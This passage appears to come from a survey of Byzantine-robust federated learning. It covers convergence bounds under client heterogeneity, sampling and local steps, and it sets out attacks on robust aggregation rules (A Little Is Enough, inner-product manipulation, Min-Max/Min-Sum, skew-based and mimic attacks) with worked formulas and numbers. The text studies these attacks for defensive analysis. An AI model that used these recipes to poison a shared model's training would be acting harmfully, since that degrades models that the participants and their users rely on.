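
In robust gradient descent, each honest client sends its exact gradient and the server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule. Let $g_t$ be the mean honest gradient in round $t$ and $R_t$ the rule's output. Combining the definition of κ with (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity gives

$$\|R_t-g_t\|^2\le\kappa\left(G^2+B^2\|g_t\|^2\right).$$

Now suppose the honest average loss is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. With a learning rate of $1/L$, a standard inequality for smooth functions yields

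$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t+1})\le\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|g_t\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|R_t-g_t\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the guaranteed progress of an honest step, and the last term is the most that the error can take back. Substituting the bound on the error shows that the loss must fall whenever

$$\|g_t\|^2>\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided that κB² < 1. Once the gradient is smaller than this, the attackers may be able to cancel all further progress. Adding up the inequality over $T$ rounds gives Allouah and colleagues' result,

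$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\cdot\frac{2L\Delta}{T},$$

where Δ is the excess loss of the starting model. The second term falls as training continues, but the first remains however long it lasts.

If the honest average loss has curvature of at least $\mu$, the remaining excess loss is $\kappa G^2/(2\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$. The table shows both residuals for $n=10$, $f=2$, $G^2=12$, $\mu=1$ and the best possible $\kappa$ of 1/3. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to shrink the second term to a given size, relative to the number needed when $B^2=0$.

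| B² | Residual squared gradient | Residual excess loss | Relative number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The ten clients reach the value in the first row exactly. Training with the median ends at θ = 0, where the mean honest gradient is −2 and its square is 4. The guarantee stops holding at B² = 3, which is also the breakdown point for two hostile clients in ten. With the trimmed mean's proven κ of 2.7, the guarantee stops holding at B² = 0.375.

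Each excess loss in the table is four times the lower bound given earlier for all algorithms. Part of the gap comes from the definition of κ. For any κ, an (f, κ)-robust rule must recover a unanimous honest group exactly, which makes its error larger when the minority was honest too. Centred clipping with a radius of 5 kept the excess loss to only 0.5, but it did so by returning $\theta-1$ when eight clients agreed on θ, which an (f, κ)-robust rule cannot do. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that the residual $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for the kind of training analysed here.

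The bound predicts how the error grows better than it predicts the error's size. Allouah and colleagues trained a least-squares model with 20 honest clients and between 1 and 19 hostile ones. On a logarithmic scale, the measured and predicted errors followed curves of much the same shape. But once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training, so the bound gave no information. The researchers attribute this to loose constants in the proof. The version they tested, for convex losses, requires only the variance of the honest gradients at the best model, but its constant is six times as large. For the ten clients, it permits an excess loss of 12, compared with 2 in the table.

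### Slower training

The factor 1−κB² also appears in the term that falls with $T$, so attackers may slow training as well as worsen its result. In a variant of the ten-client example, every honest client's best model is 0, but clients 1 and 2 send the gradient θ while clients 3–8, whose losses are flatter, send θ/5. The hostile clients 9 and 10 also send θ/5. The mean honest gradient is 0.4θ, but eight of the ten updates equal θ/5, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return θ/5. With the learning rate $1/L=2.5$, the honest mean would take the model to 0 in a single step. Under attack, each step only halves θ, which cuts the excess loss to a quarter of its previous value. Here B² is 0.75 and κB² is 1/4, so this is exactly the delay that the bound allows.

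An operator who knew what was happening could undo this delay by doubling the server's steps, so the example does not show that every algorithm must slow down. Allouah and colleagues saw slower convergence in their experiments but left open whether it is unavoidable.

Later work has not settled whether the speed of convergence must depend on the factor 1−κB². Ruan and colleagues' upper bound contains the factor in both the residual error and the speed of convergence, but their lower bounds establish it only in the residual error. Shi and colleagues prove lower bounds on the amount of computation, but they assume B = 0, which makes the factor 1.

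### Noisy gradients and the cost of accuracy

In practice, clients usually estimate their gradients from small random batches of data. This noise would average out by itself, but it spreads the honest updates further apart, and the permitted error of a robust rule grows with that spread. Attackers can then add a steady bias that passes for noise. Ruan and colleagues show that, if σ² is the variance of the noise, the residual rises to the order of

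$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Local momentum removes the σ² from this expression. Each honest client sends $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$, a running average of roughly its last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, or ten gradients for β = 0.9. This averaging reduces each client's own noise but not the differences between clients, so $G^2$ remains.

Shi and colleagues ask how much computation a given accuracy requires. They split the final gradient into a Byzantine error of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$, which never vanishes, and an optimisation error ε, which further training can reduce. For non-convex losses, they prove that every honest client must compute at least on the order of

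$$\frac{L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L\Delta\,\sigma^2}{(n-f)\,\varepsilon^4}+\frac{L\Delta\,\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

stochastic gradients, where Δ is again the excess loss at the start. The middle term shrinks as more honest clients share the work. The last term is the price of robustness, and extra clients do not reduce it if the hostile fraction stays the same. With a fifth of the clients hostile and κ = 1/3, it is 2.7 times the middle term for ten clients and 267 times for a thousand, apart from constants. The bound applies to the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may need less.

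The same paper presents methods intended to reach these limits. For non-convex losses, it uses variance reduction, which cancels some of the noise using earlier gradients, and the complexity matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, it adds Nesterov acceleration, which extrapolates from previous steps. Without noise, this reduces the number of rounds from order $L/\mu$ to order $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, for example from 100 to 10. However, the guaranteed Byzantine error for strongly convex losses is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{L/\mu}$.

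Acceleration can also make training more vulnerable to hostile clients. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) considers a server that minimises a proxy loss, which saves rounds when the proxy closely resembles the clients' loss. Its guarantee for an accelerated version requires $f/(n-2f)$ to be at most of the order of $(\mu/L)^2$. If $L/\mu$ is 100, this allows, ignoring constants, about one hostile client in ten thousand. The version without acceleration tolerates more attackers but converges more slowly.

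### Sampled clients and local steps

The bounds so far assume that every client takes part in every round and sends one gradient. Federated systems for phones usually select a few clients at a time and let each take several training steps before sending an update. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) analyse both practices for FedRo, a version of FedAvg that replaces the average with a robust rule.

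The server samples clients in each round, so the fraction that is hostile varies. If a fifth of a large population is hostile and the server selects ten clients per round, at least half of those selected are hostile in about 3.3 per cent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the probability of at least one such round is 96 per cent. Attackers can control the result of that round, which may be enough to ruin the model.

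The server therefore needs to select more clients and to prepare for a hostile fraction above the average. Suppose it draws $\hat n$ clients per round and uses a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ hostile ones. The analysis guarantees that no round among $T$ exceeds this limit, with probability at least $p$, if the server selects everyone or if

$$\hat n\ge\frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\;f/n)},\qquad D(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

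The function $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tolerated fraction lies above the true one. With a true fraction of 20 per cent and a 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 rounds, a rule that tolerates 40 per cent needs about 110 clients per round, and one that tolerates 30 per cent needs about 410.

A higher tolerance loosens the error bound, because κ is at least $\hat f/(\hat n-2\hat f)$. The lowest possible κ is 1/3 at a tolerance of 20 per cent, 0.75 at 30 per cent and 2 at 40 per cent. With $G^2=12$ and B = 0, the residual squared gradient in the earlier bound would rise from 4 to 9 and then to 24. Larger samples allow a lower tolerance and a smaller error, but the improvement levels off beyond a certain sample size.

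Local steps have two opposing effects. A client that takes $K$ steps effectively averages $K$ noisy gradients, so its update is less noisy. At the same time its model drifts towards the optimum for its own data, which makes honest updates differ more. An earlier bound by Data and Diggavi (2021) had an error that grew in proportion to $K$. Allouah and colleagues' analysis of FedRo shows that sufficiently small local steps control the drift, and the lasting error is then of the order of

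$$\frac{\hat f}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+G^2\right),$$

again with B = 0. If σ² and $G^2$ are both 12, the bracket falls from 24 for one local step to 13.2 for ten and 12.1 for a hundred. Further local work cannot bring it below 12, because the differences in the clients' data remain.

Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024) find a similar limit for their method, RAGA, in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*. Clients average the gradients from any number of local steps, and the server takes a geometric median of these averages, weighted by dataset size. Training converges if hostile clients hold less than half the data, but it reaches the exact optimum only as the differences between clients vanish. The proof also assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed length. Strongly convex losses can meet this assumption only within a limited region, because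 their gradients grow without bound far from the minimum.

### When one model fits every honest client

The bounds are more encouraging when a single model minimises every honest client's loss, because then G = 0 and the residual $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ is zero whenever κB² < 1. For example, attackers slow down training for the clients with gradients θ and θ/5, but it still converges to the right model. Over-parameterised models may be able to minimise every honest client's loss even when the clients' data look very different.

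The exact-convergence result of Karimireddy and colleagues also covers noisy gradients with momentum. It depends on an aggregation rule that adjusts automatically to the current spread of the updates, because a rule with a fixed tolerance would keep admitting the same amount of bias even as the honest gradients became more alike. The condition κB² < 1 is much easier to meet than Karimireddy and colleagues' limit on B², but it was derived for exact gradients.

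B can be too large even when one model fits every honest client. For convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² is at most $2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 100, this bound is 199, and if B² is that large, the condition κB² < 1 permits fewer than one hostile client in 201. The true B² may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier example of clients with completely flat losses, one model suited all the honest clients, yet B² was 3. If the attackers there send zero, eight of the ten updates are zero, so every (f, κ)-robust rule returns zero and the model never moves.

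### Deriving the differences from a regression model

All these results take G and B as given. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead derive corresponding quantities from a model of how the data arise. In their linear case, honest client $i$ has a true parameter $\theta_i^*$ and observes

$$Y=\theta_i^*X+V,$$

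where $X$ is the input and $V$ is random label noise. In each round, every honest client draws τ new examples and sends the gradient of its squared error.

With one parameter and no label noise, the gradient is $2s_i(\theta-\theta_i^*)$, where $s_i$ is the average of $X^2$ in the client's batch. Suppose all clients have the same true parameter and $X$ is uniformly distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $s_i$ is close to 1 but varies by chance, with variance $0.8/\tau$. This variation alone makes the clients' gradients differ, and the differences grow with the distance from the true parameter, as the B term allows. Here B² is about $0.8/\tau$, or 0.08 for batches of ten and 0.008 for batches of a hundred.

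Different true parameters produce differences that do not shrink. Toso and colleagues measure them by Γ, the average squared distance between the true parameters of two honest clients. If two of eight honest clients have the true parameter 8 and six have 0, Γ is 24 for every batch size. In general, their equivalent of $G^2$ consists of Γ and a label-noise term that falls as $1/\tau$, while their equivalent of B² is itself of order $1/\tau$. With an (f, κ)-robust rule, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

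$$\frac{\Delta}{T}+\kappa\,\Gamma+\text{terms that fall as }\frac1\tau .$$

More rounds reduce the contribution of the initial excess loss Δ, and larger batches reduce the last terms, but neither reduces κΓ. The guarantee holds for any fixed κ if fewer than half the clients are hostile and τ exceeds a minimum that the paper calls the burn-in. A larger κ may require a larger batch, so the condition κB² < 1 becomes a requirement on the amount of data.

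This is consistent with the lower breakdown points found earlier, because the assumptions exclude their main cause. The inputs must be bounded and isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Every honest client's expected loss then has the same curvature, and a batch's curvature differs only by chance. A hospital that never sees a certain disease violates this assumption, and larger batches from the same hospital would not help. Toso and colleagues note that whitening, a rescaling of the inputs, can make them isotropic if their covariance is known and they vary in every direction. But if clients' inputs have different covariances and each client applies its own rescaling, the rescaled true parameters generally differ even where the original ones agreed, which moves the problem from B into Γ.

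The nonlinear version also assumes that all honest clients have the same distribution of inputs, that the model's output does not change too fast with its parameters, and that the honest average loss meets a condition that rules out poor stationary points. The minimum batch size also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which could be impractical for a large neural network. Even in the linear case, clients need new examples in every round, so 1,000 rounds with batches of 100 take 100,000 examples per client. The analysis therefore does not cover a hospital that trains repeatedly on the same records. Toso and colleagues leave fixed datasets to future work, along with local steps, sampled clients and attackers whose identities change during training.

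## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

The bounds on robust training allow the error in each round to grow with the variance of the honest updates. Attackers can exploit this with updates that lie closer to the honest mean than many honest updates do, so a server that discards outliers has no basis for discarding theirs.

### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, introduced what has become a standard test attack. For each parameter, the hostile clients estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest updates. (In this section μ is a mean, not a curvature, and σ covers every difference between honest updates, whatever its cause.) As later papers define the attack, every hostile client then sends

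$$\mu - z\sigma ,$$

where $z$ is a small constant. To see how attackers choose it, take 25 clients, 5 of them hostile, and a server that uses the median, which is the 13th value in order. If eight honest values lie below the hostile one, the five hostile values fill places 9 to 13 and the median is hostile. Eight is 40 per cent of the 20 honest clients. In a normal distribution, 40 per cent of values lie more than 0.25σ below the mean, so $z$ is about 0.25, which is also the figure in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues.

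The server now uses roughly μ − 0.25σ instead of μ. Suppose μ is 0.5. If σ = 1, the combined update is 0.25, and the model learns at half speed. If σ = 4, the combined update is −0.5, and the model takes a step of the correct size in the wrong direction. The attack subtracts the same amount whatever the sign of μ, so a parameter with a mean of −0.5 and σ = 4 would get −1.5, which is in the right direction but three times the correct size.

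Repeating the calculation for other numbers of hostile clients gives the following results for μ = 0.5.

| Hostile clients out of 25 | z | Median if σ = 1 | Median if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.54 | −0.04 | −1.67 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −0.34 | −2.87 |

When honest clients' updates vary widely, fewer hostile clients can do more damage. Five hostile clients among very different honest ones distort this update more than ten do among similar ones.

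More extreme values would gain the attackers little against the median. If the five hostile clients each sent minus a million, the median would be the eighth-lowest honest value, on average about 0.3σ below the mean. Extreme values would do more damage to the trimmed mean. They would move it by about 0.4σ, because the server would discard five high honest values along with the five hostile ones, whereas the attack at $z=0.25$ moves it by only 0.08σ. Against a trimmed mean, staying within the honest spread therefore does less damage and is worthwhile only if the server also checks for extreme values.

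Krum is more exposed because, in models with many parameters, a hostile update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. If honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$, since both deviate from the mean. The squared distance between a hostile update and an honest one is only about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. With 25 clients and $z=0.25$, the 18 distances that Krum adds up come to about $14.9\,d\sigma^2$ for a hostile update and $31.3\,d\sigma^2$ for an honest one, so Krum picks a hostile one. Even at $z=1$, the hostile total is lower, at $28\,d\sigma^2$ compared with $36\,d\sigma^2$.

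Baruch and colleagues tested how large a shift a model can tolerate by changing every client's parameters by a multiple of σ. A shift of 1σ reduced accuracy from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to its harder photographs, because clients' updates soon become similar on digits but vary more on the photographs, which leaves more room for an attacker. Their clients all had data from one distribution, and Karimireddy and colleagues report that the attack is much stronger when the distributions differ.

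In a second test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the 51 clients were hostile and used $z=1$. Accuracy fell by 66 per cent of its original value under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging. Bulyan selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly, then takes their trimmed mean. Accuracy under Krum dropped to about 20 per cent, almost the same as when every client sent shifted parameters, which would be expected if Krum chose a hostile update in nearly every round. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2σ, but a single client could still have controlled it by sending enormous values.

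The strength of "A Little Is Enough" varies between papers, so a defence that survives it in one paper may not have faced the version used in another. For ten hostile clients out of 51, the original formula for $z$ gives about 0.49, and the version that Karimireddy and colleagues use gives 0.28. The shift of 1σ in this test was at least twice as large as either.

### Why a single round reveals nothing

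With $z=0.25$, a hostile value lies at about the 40th percentile of the honest ones, so it does not stand out. The damage comes from repeating the same shift, because training stops making progress once the honest mean gradient has shrunk to $z\sigma$. If σ = 4, that happens at a mean gradient of 1. A model with a mean gradient of 0.5 is already closer to the optimum than this stopping point, so the attack pushes it back.

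The server could identify the attackers by averaging each client's updates over many rounds if honest clients differed only because they draw random batches. After 64 rounds, if μ changed little, an honest client's average would vary around μ with a standard deviation of σ/8, and a hostile client's average would be two of these standard deviations below μ. But averaging, like local momentum, does not remove differences between the clients' data. Where these differences cause the spread, the hostile clients stay at the 40th percentile.

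### Fixing the direction or the distance

In Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's inner-product manipulation attack, the hostile clients send $-\varepsilon g$, which is the honest mean gradient $g$ reversed and rescaled. The aim is to give the combined update a negative inner product with $g$, meaning the two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. A small step against such an update raises the honest clients' average loss.

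With five hostile clients out of 25 and ε = 0.1, the value that Karimireddy and colleagues use, the plain mean is $0.78g$, so training only slows down. The median can do worse. If μ is again 0.5, the hostile clients send −0.05. For σ = 1, about six honest values lie below that, and the median is an honest value near 0.2. For σ = 4, about nine do, so the hostile values fill places 10 to 14 of the 25 sorted values and the median is −0.05. The model then moves slowly in the wrong direction, although the hostile value is close to the middle of the honest ones. The original result is that a large enough variance lets attackers make the inner product negative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that this result covers only the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

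In two other attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, the attackers instead start at the mean of the honest updates, choose a direction and move the hostile update as far as a limit allows. The limit is meant to keep the update inconspicuous. Under Min-Max, the hostile update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. The Min-Sum limit is equivalent to keeping the hostile update no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update is.

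Suppose four honest clients send 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the attackers want a low result. They can send a value as low as 2 under Min-Max, or 1.5 under Min-Sum. If the fourth client had sent 10 instead of 6, the Min-Sum limit would fall to −0.5, so a single unusual honest client would let the attackers change their update from positive to negative. The Min-Max limit would stay at 2 here, but with more parameters it can loosen too, because attackers can move in a different direction from the unusual client.

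Papers do not always use these names consistently. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses "min-max" for updates of the form μ − cσ, which is in effect "A Little Is Enough" with a freely chosen strength. The defence it proposes learns from past combined updates the directions in which training usually moves, applies Krum within those directions, and filters out clients whose updates stray too far outside them. In tests on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, the defence was competitive against several attacks whose updates strayed in this way, but it had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against the min-max updates, which remained "spectrally indistinguishable" from honest ones. Ordinary Krum averaged only 26 to 28 per cent accuracy across the attacks.

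### Skewed honest updates

Variance measures how widely honest updates spread, but not the shape of their distribution. Suppose eight honest clients send 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. Their mean is 2 but their median is 1, because seven of them form a dense group at the low end. A symmetrical set with the same mean and variance would have a median of 2. A rule that looks for the densest group therefore underestimates the mean even before anyone attacks. Hostile clients that join this group make it look larger and make the honest client that sent 9 look more like an attacker.

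Liu and colleagues report that honest gradients in federated training are skewed in this way. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest clients and α = 0.1, then plotted the gradients from six randomly chosen rounds, each on a plane. A dense group of gradients lay to one side of the honest mean. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet-12, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The evidence is mainly these plots. The researchers acknowledge that the honest mean may not appear at the average position of the plotted points, because the mapping is not linear.

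They then built an attack that places hostile updates inside the dense group. Robust rules are vulnerable to this almost by definition, because an (f, κ)-robust rule must return something close to the mean of any tightly packed group of $n-f$ updates, even if that group includes hostile updates and leaves out honest ones from clients with rare data.

Liu and colleagues made a fifth of the clients hostile and tested seven defences: the median, the geometric median, centred clipping, Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum), DnC (which discards updates that stand out along the main direction of variation), Aksel and RBTM. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy in per cent under the most damaging of six earlier attacks, and the second is the accuracy under the attack that uses skew.

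| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6 / 42.9 | 52.7 / 27.2 | 62.1 / 22.1 |
| Median | 49.2 / 48.3 | 51.4 / 43.0 | 58.4 / 55.2 |
| Geometric median | 53.6 / 52.9 | 59.7 / 43.3 | 66.2 / 39.4 |
| Aksel | 46.7 / 38.3 | 54.1 / 38.1 | 34.2 / 16.6 |
| Centred clipping | 51.0 / 50.7 | 11.4 / 8.3 | 72.1 / 18.9 |
| DnC | 60.8 / 59.2 | 59.8 / 53.4 | 75.4 / 17.6 |
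| RBTM | 46.8 / 44.8 | 55.3 / 38.8 | 53.4 / 39.3 |

The comparison does not include accuracy without attackers, so these figures show how much more damage the new attack does than the earlier ones, not the total loss. The largest gap, 57.8 percentage points, is for DnC on FEMNIST, where DnC had resisted the earlier attacks best. On CIFAR-10, the gap is less than two points for five of the seven defences. The result for centred clipping on ImageNet-12 is not very informative, because accuracy was already only 11 to 21 per cent under the earlier attacks.

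Nearest-neighbour mixing did not solve the problem. On ImageNet-12, DnC reached 38.9 per cent with mixing, compared with 53.4 per cent without it.

The set-up somewhat favours the new attack, because Liu and colleagues tried it at eight strengths and reported the lowest resulting test accuracy, but gave each earlier attack only one fixed setting. For "A Little Is Enough" this was $z=1.5$, six times the value the formula gives for ten hostile clients out of 50. Tuning cannot explain the whole gap, however, since on ImageNet-12 the new attack at a single standard strength beat the earlier ones in most cases.

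On FEMNIST the server selected only ten clients per round, so if it chose them at random, hostile clients would have made up at least half of the selection in about 26 of the 800 rounds. The earlier attacks had the same advantage but did much less damage.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the attack does more harm on ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST because the honest gradients there are more skewed. This fits their finding that the new attack's advantage over the old ones shrank as the clients' data became more alike.

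### What attackers have to know

All these attacks require some knowledge of the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues point out that if every client's data come from the same distribution, attackers can estimate μ and σ using only the clients they control. They don't have to break into those clients' devices if they can intercept and alter the messages between the clients and the server.

This is much harder when data differ. The average of five clients' honest updates typically misses μ by σ/√5, or 0.45σ, which is more than the intended shift of 0.25σ. Error from random batches changes from round to round and largely cancels out, but error from unusual data on the attackers' clients persists. Heterogeneity therefore widens the range of updates that attackers can send without standing out, but it also makes that range harder to estimate from their own clients. Liu and colleagues avoid this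 difficulty by assuming that the attackers know the honest gradients.

Attackers could work out the combined update from how the server's model changes between one round and the next, but not how widely the individual updates were spread. They also see the change only if the server selects one of their clients in both rounds. To have a client in half of all rounds, attackers need to control about 1.4 per cent of the population if the server selects 50 clients at a time, but only 0.014 per cent if it selects 5,000.

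### How many clients attackers could control

In most of the tests above, attackers controlled about a fifth of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems in everyday use. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had earlier devised Min-Max and Min-Sum, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard.

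Their argument is mainly about cost. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would take 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent access to compromised ones or exploit a flaw in a popular app. To send chosen updates, the attacker would also have to break into the training software and keep up with its frequent changes. Anyone able to do this at scale could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10 per cent of installations, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

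Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore propose that attackers who write their own updates, as in all the attacks described here, could realistically control at most 0.01 per cent of devices. For attackers who can only tamper with the training data on a device, they propose a maximum of 0.1 per cent. They base these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised devices. For a billion phones, 0.01 per cent is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. That is expensive, but some adversaries could afford it.

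When only one client in 10,000 is hostile, "A Little Is Enough" can hardly move a median. For small shares, $z$ is about 1.25 times the hostile fraction, so the attack allows an average shift of 0.000125σ. With 50 clients per round, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. With 5,000 per round, 39 per cent of rounds do, but usually with just one hostile client among the 5,000. The smallest possible robustness coefficient κ also falls, from about 0.33 when a fifth of the clients are hostile to 0.0001 when one in 10,000 is.

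Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 to 50 of them per round, using stronger attacks than earlier papers had. Even with plain averaging, training converged. When 0.01 per cent of clients sent manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent on FEMNIST, from 86.6 to 82.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. They describe this as highly robust. That is fair compared with earlier claims that one hostile client prevents convergence, but a loss of ten points is substantial. In the same paper, they call a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent significant for a working service, and add that a provider might never notice it, having no benchmark for the accuracy the model could have reached.

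The claim that small shares of hostile clients do little harm is stronger for systems with a simple defence. With 1 per cent of clients hostile, a hundred times the proposed limit for manipulated updates, models protected by robust rules lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Norm bounding, which is centred clipping around zero, protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. These experiments predate the attack based on skew, but Liu and colleagues tested that attack only with 10 to 40 per cent of clients hostile, so their results do not contradict the claim.

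The argument also assumes that the operator already prevents attackers from registering large numbers of fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider unable to stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. Some networks cannot meet this standard. Dang and colleagues describe networks of sensors and other connected devices that are poorly isolated and irregularly patched, and an attacker can physically reach some of these devices. Gateways there may combine model updates from several devices, so an attacker who takes over one gateway could control the updates sent for all the devices behind it.

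Compromised clients cannot be a small share of the total among hospitals or banks. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10 per cent of the clients, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely in this setting because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These are reasons to expect few attacks, but they do not limit the damage from one. In this example, κ cannot be below 0.125, which is more than a thousand times its minimum for phones at the proposed limit.

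## Majority-seeking rules and attackers who copy an honest client

Most robust rules favour updates that resemble many others. If honest clients fall into groups that disagree, such a rule tends to follow the largest group and neglect the rest, even when nobody attacks. Attackers can also make a group larger by sending copies of an honest client's update.

### Errors without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with honest clients that hold either +1 or −1 in nearly equal numbers. If eleven clients hold +1 and ten hold −1, the mean is 0.05, but the median and geometric median are both 1. Krum, set to expect no hostile clients, returns the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 19 nearest neighbours. That sum is 36 for a client at +1 and 40 for a client at −1, so Krum also returns 1. If one client switched from +1 to −1, the mean would fall only to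 −0.05, while the other three results would jump to −1.

Suppose these values are the clients' best models, with losses $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$. Training with the median ends at θ = 1, which is ideal for eleven clients but leaves each of the other ten with a loss of 2. At θ = 0.05, where the honest clients' average loss is smallest, each of those ten would have a loss of 0.55.

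Tripathi and colleagues warn that Krum may switch back and forth between honest groups. Averaging over many rounds does not necessarily recover the population mean. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population hold +1, the rest hold −1, and the server draws 21 clients at random in each round. The +1 clients are in the majority in about 83 per cent of rounds, so the output of Krum or the median averages 0.65 over many rounds, although the population mean is 0.2.

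To test the effect on a real task, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with no hostile clients. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had roughly 500 times as many examples as the rarest. They then sorted the images by label and split them into equal blocks, one per client. The table shows the test accuracy in per cent, alongside results for identically distributed data.

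| Rule | Identically distributed | Split by label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The paper's main text gives the number of clients as 20, but its appendix gives 24. Either way, about half the clients have only the most common digit, and one client has every example of the five rarest digits.

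The test images had the same imbalance, which makes the models look better than they are. The most common digit made up about 50 per cent of the images, the next 25 per cent and the third 12.5 per cent. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score 75 per cent, and one that recognised three about 87. The researchers conclude that the models trained with Krum and the medians learned only the two or three most common digits. On a test set with equal numbers of every digit, such models would score 20 to 30 per cent. An operator who checked overall accuracy on the imbalanced images might see 80 per cent and not realise that the model could not recognise most digits.

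Only one client has examples of one of the rarest digits, and its updates would raise the model's score for that digit on those images. The other clients' updates lower the score, because a high score for that digit is always a mistake on their data, so the median update lowers it too. The model therefore never learns the digit, and the one client's updates remain unusual throughout training. Larger batches don't help, because the disagreement comes from the data, not from random noise.

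The mean gives the unusual client a weight of one in 20 or 24 in every round. Its 98.75 per cent accuracy does not prove that the model learned every digit, because the three rarest digits together make up only 0.7 per cent of the test images. Centred clipping equals the mean when every update is within the clipping radius (10 here) of the guess. The two rules' almost identical accuracies suggest that clipping had little effect. The other rules improved when the server first averaged small random groups of updates, a step called bucketing.

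### Who loses when rare data are excluded

In a real system, the client with the rare digits might be the only one of ten hospitals that treats a certain disease. If the server ignores that hospital's updates, the model performs worse for the hospital's patients, even though the hospital put resources into taking part. The model also performs worse for anyone with the disease who later goes to one of the other nine.

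*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that established robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, especially clients from minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that such exclusion can reinforce itself. This could happen because clients for whom the model works badly have less reason to stay, and each departure makes their kind of data rarer.

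Allouah and colleagues, who design robust rules, acknowledge in their paper on FedRo that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. They describe a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

### The mimic attack

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the mimic attack, in which all the hostile clients send exact copies of one honest client's updates. No test of an update's content can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The attack works by overrepresenting the copied client.

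Suppose ten honest clients send +1, ten send −1 and five hostile clients copy one of the clients at +1. The honest mean is 0. The mean of all 25 updates is 0.2, the trimmed mean is 0.33 and the median is 1. Krum picks the update with the lowest score. A client at +1 scores 16 and a client at −1 scores 36, so Krum also returns 1.

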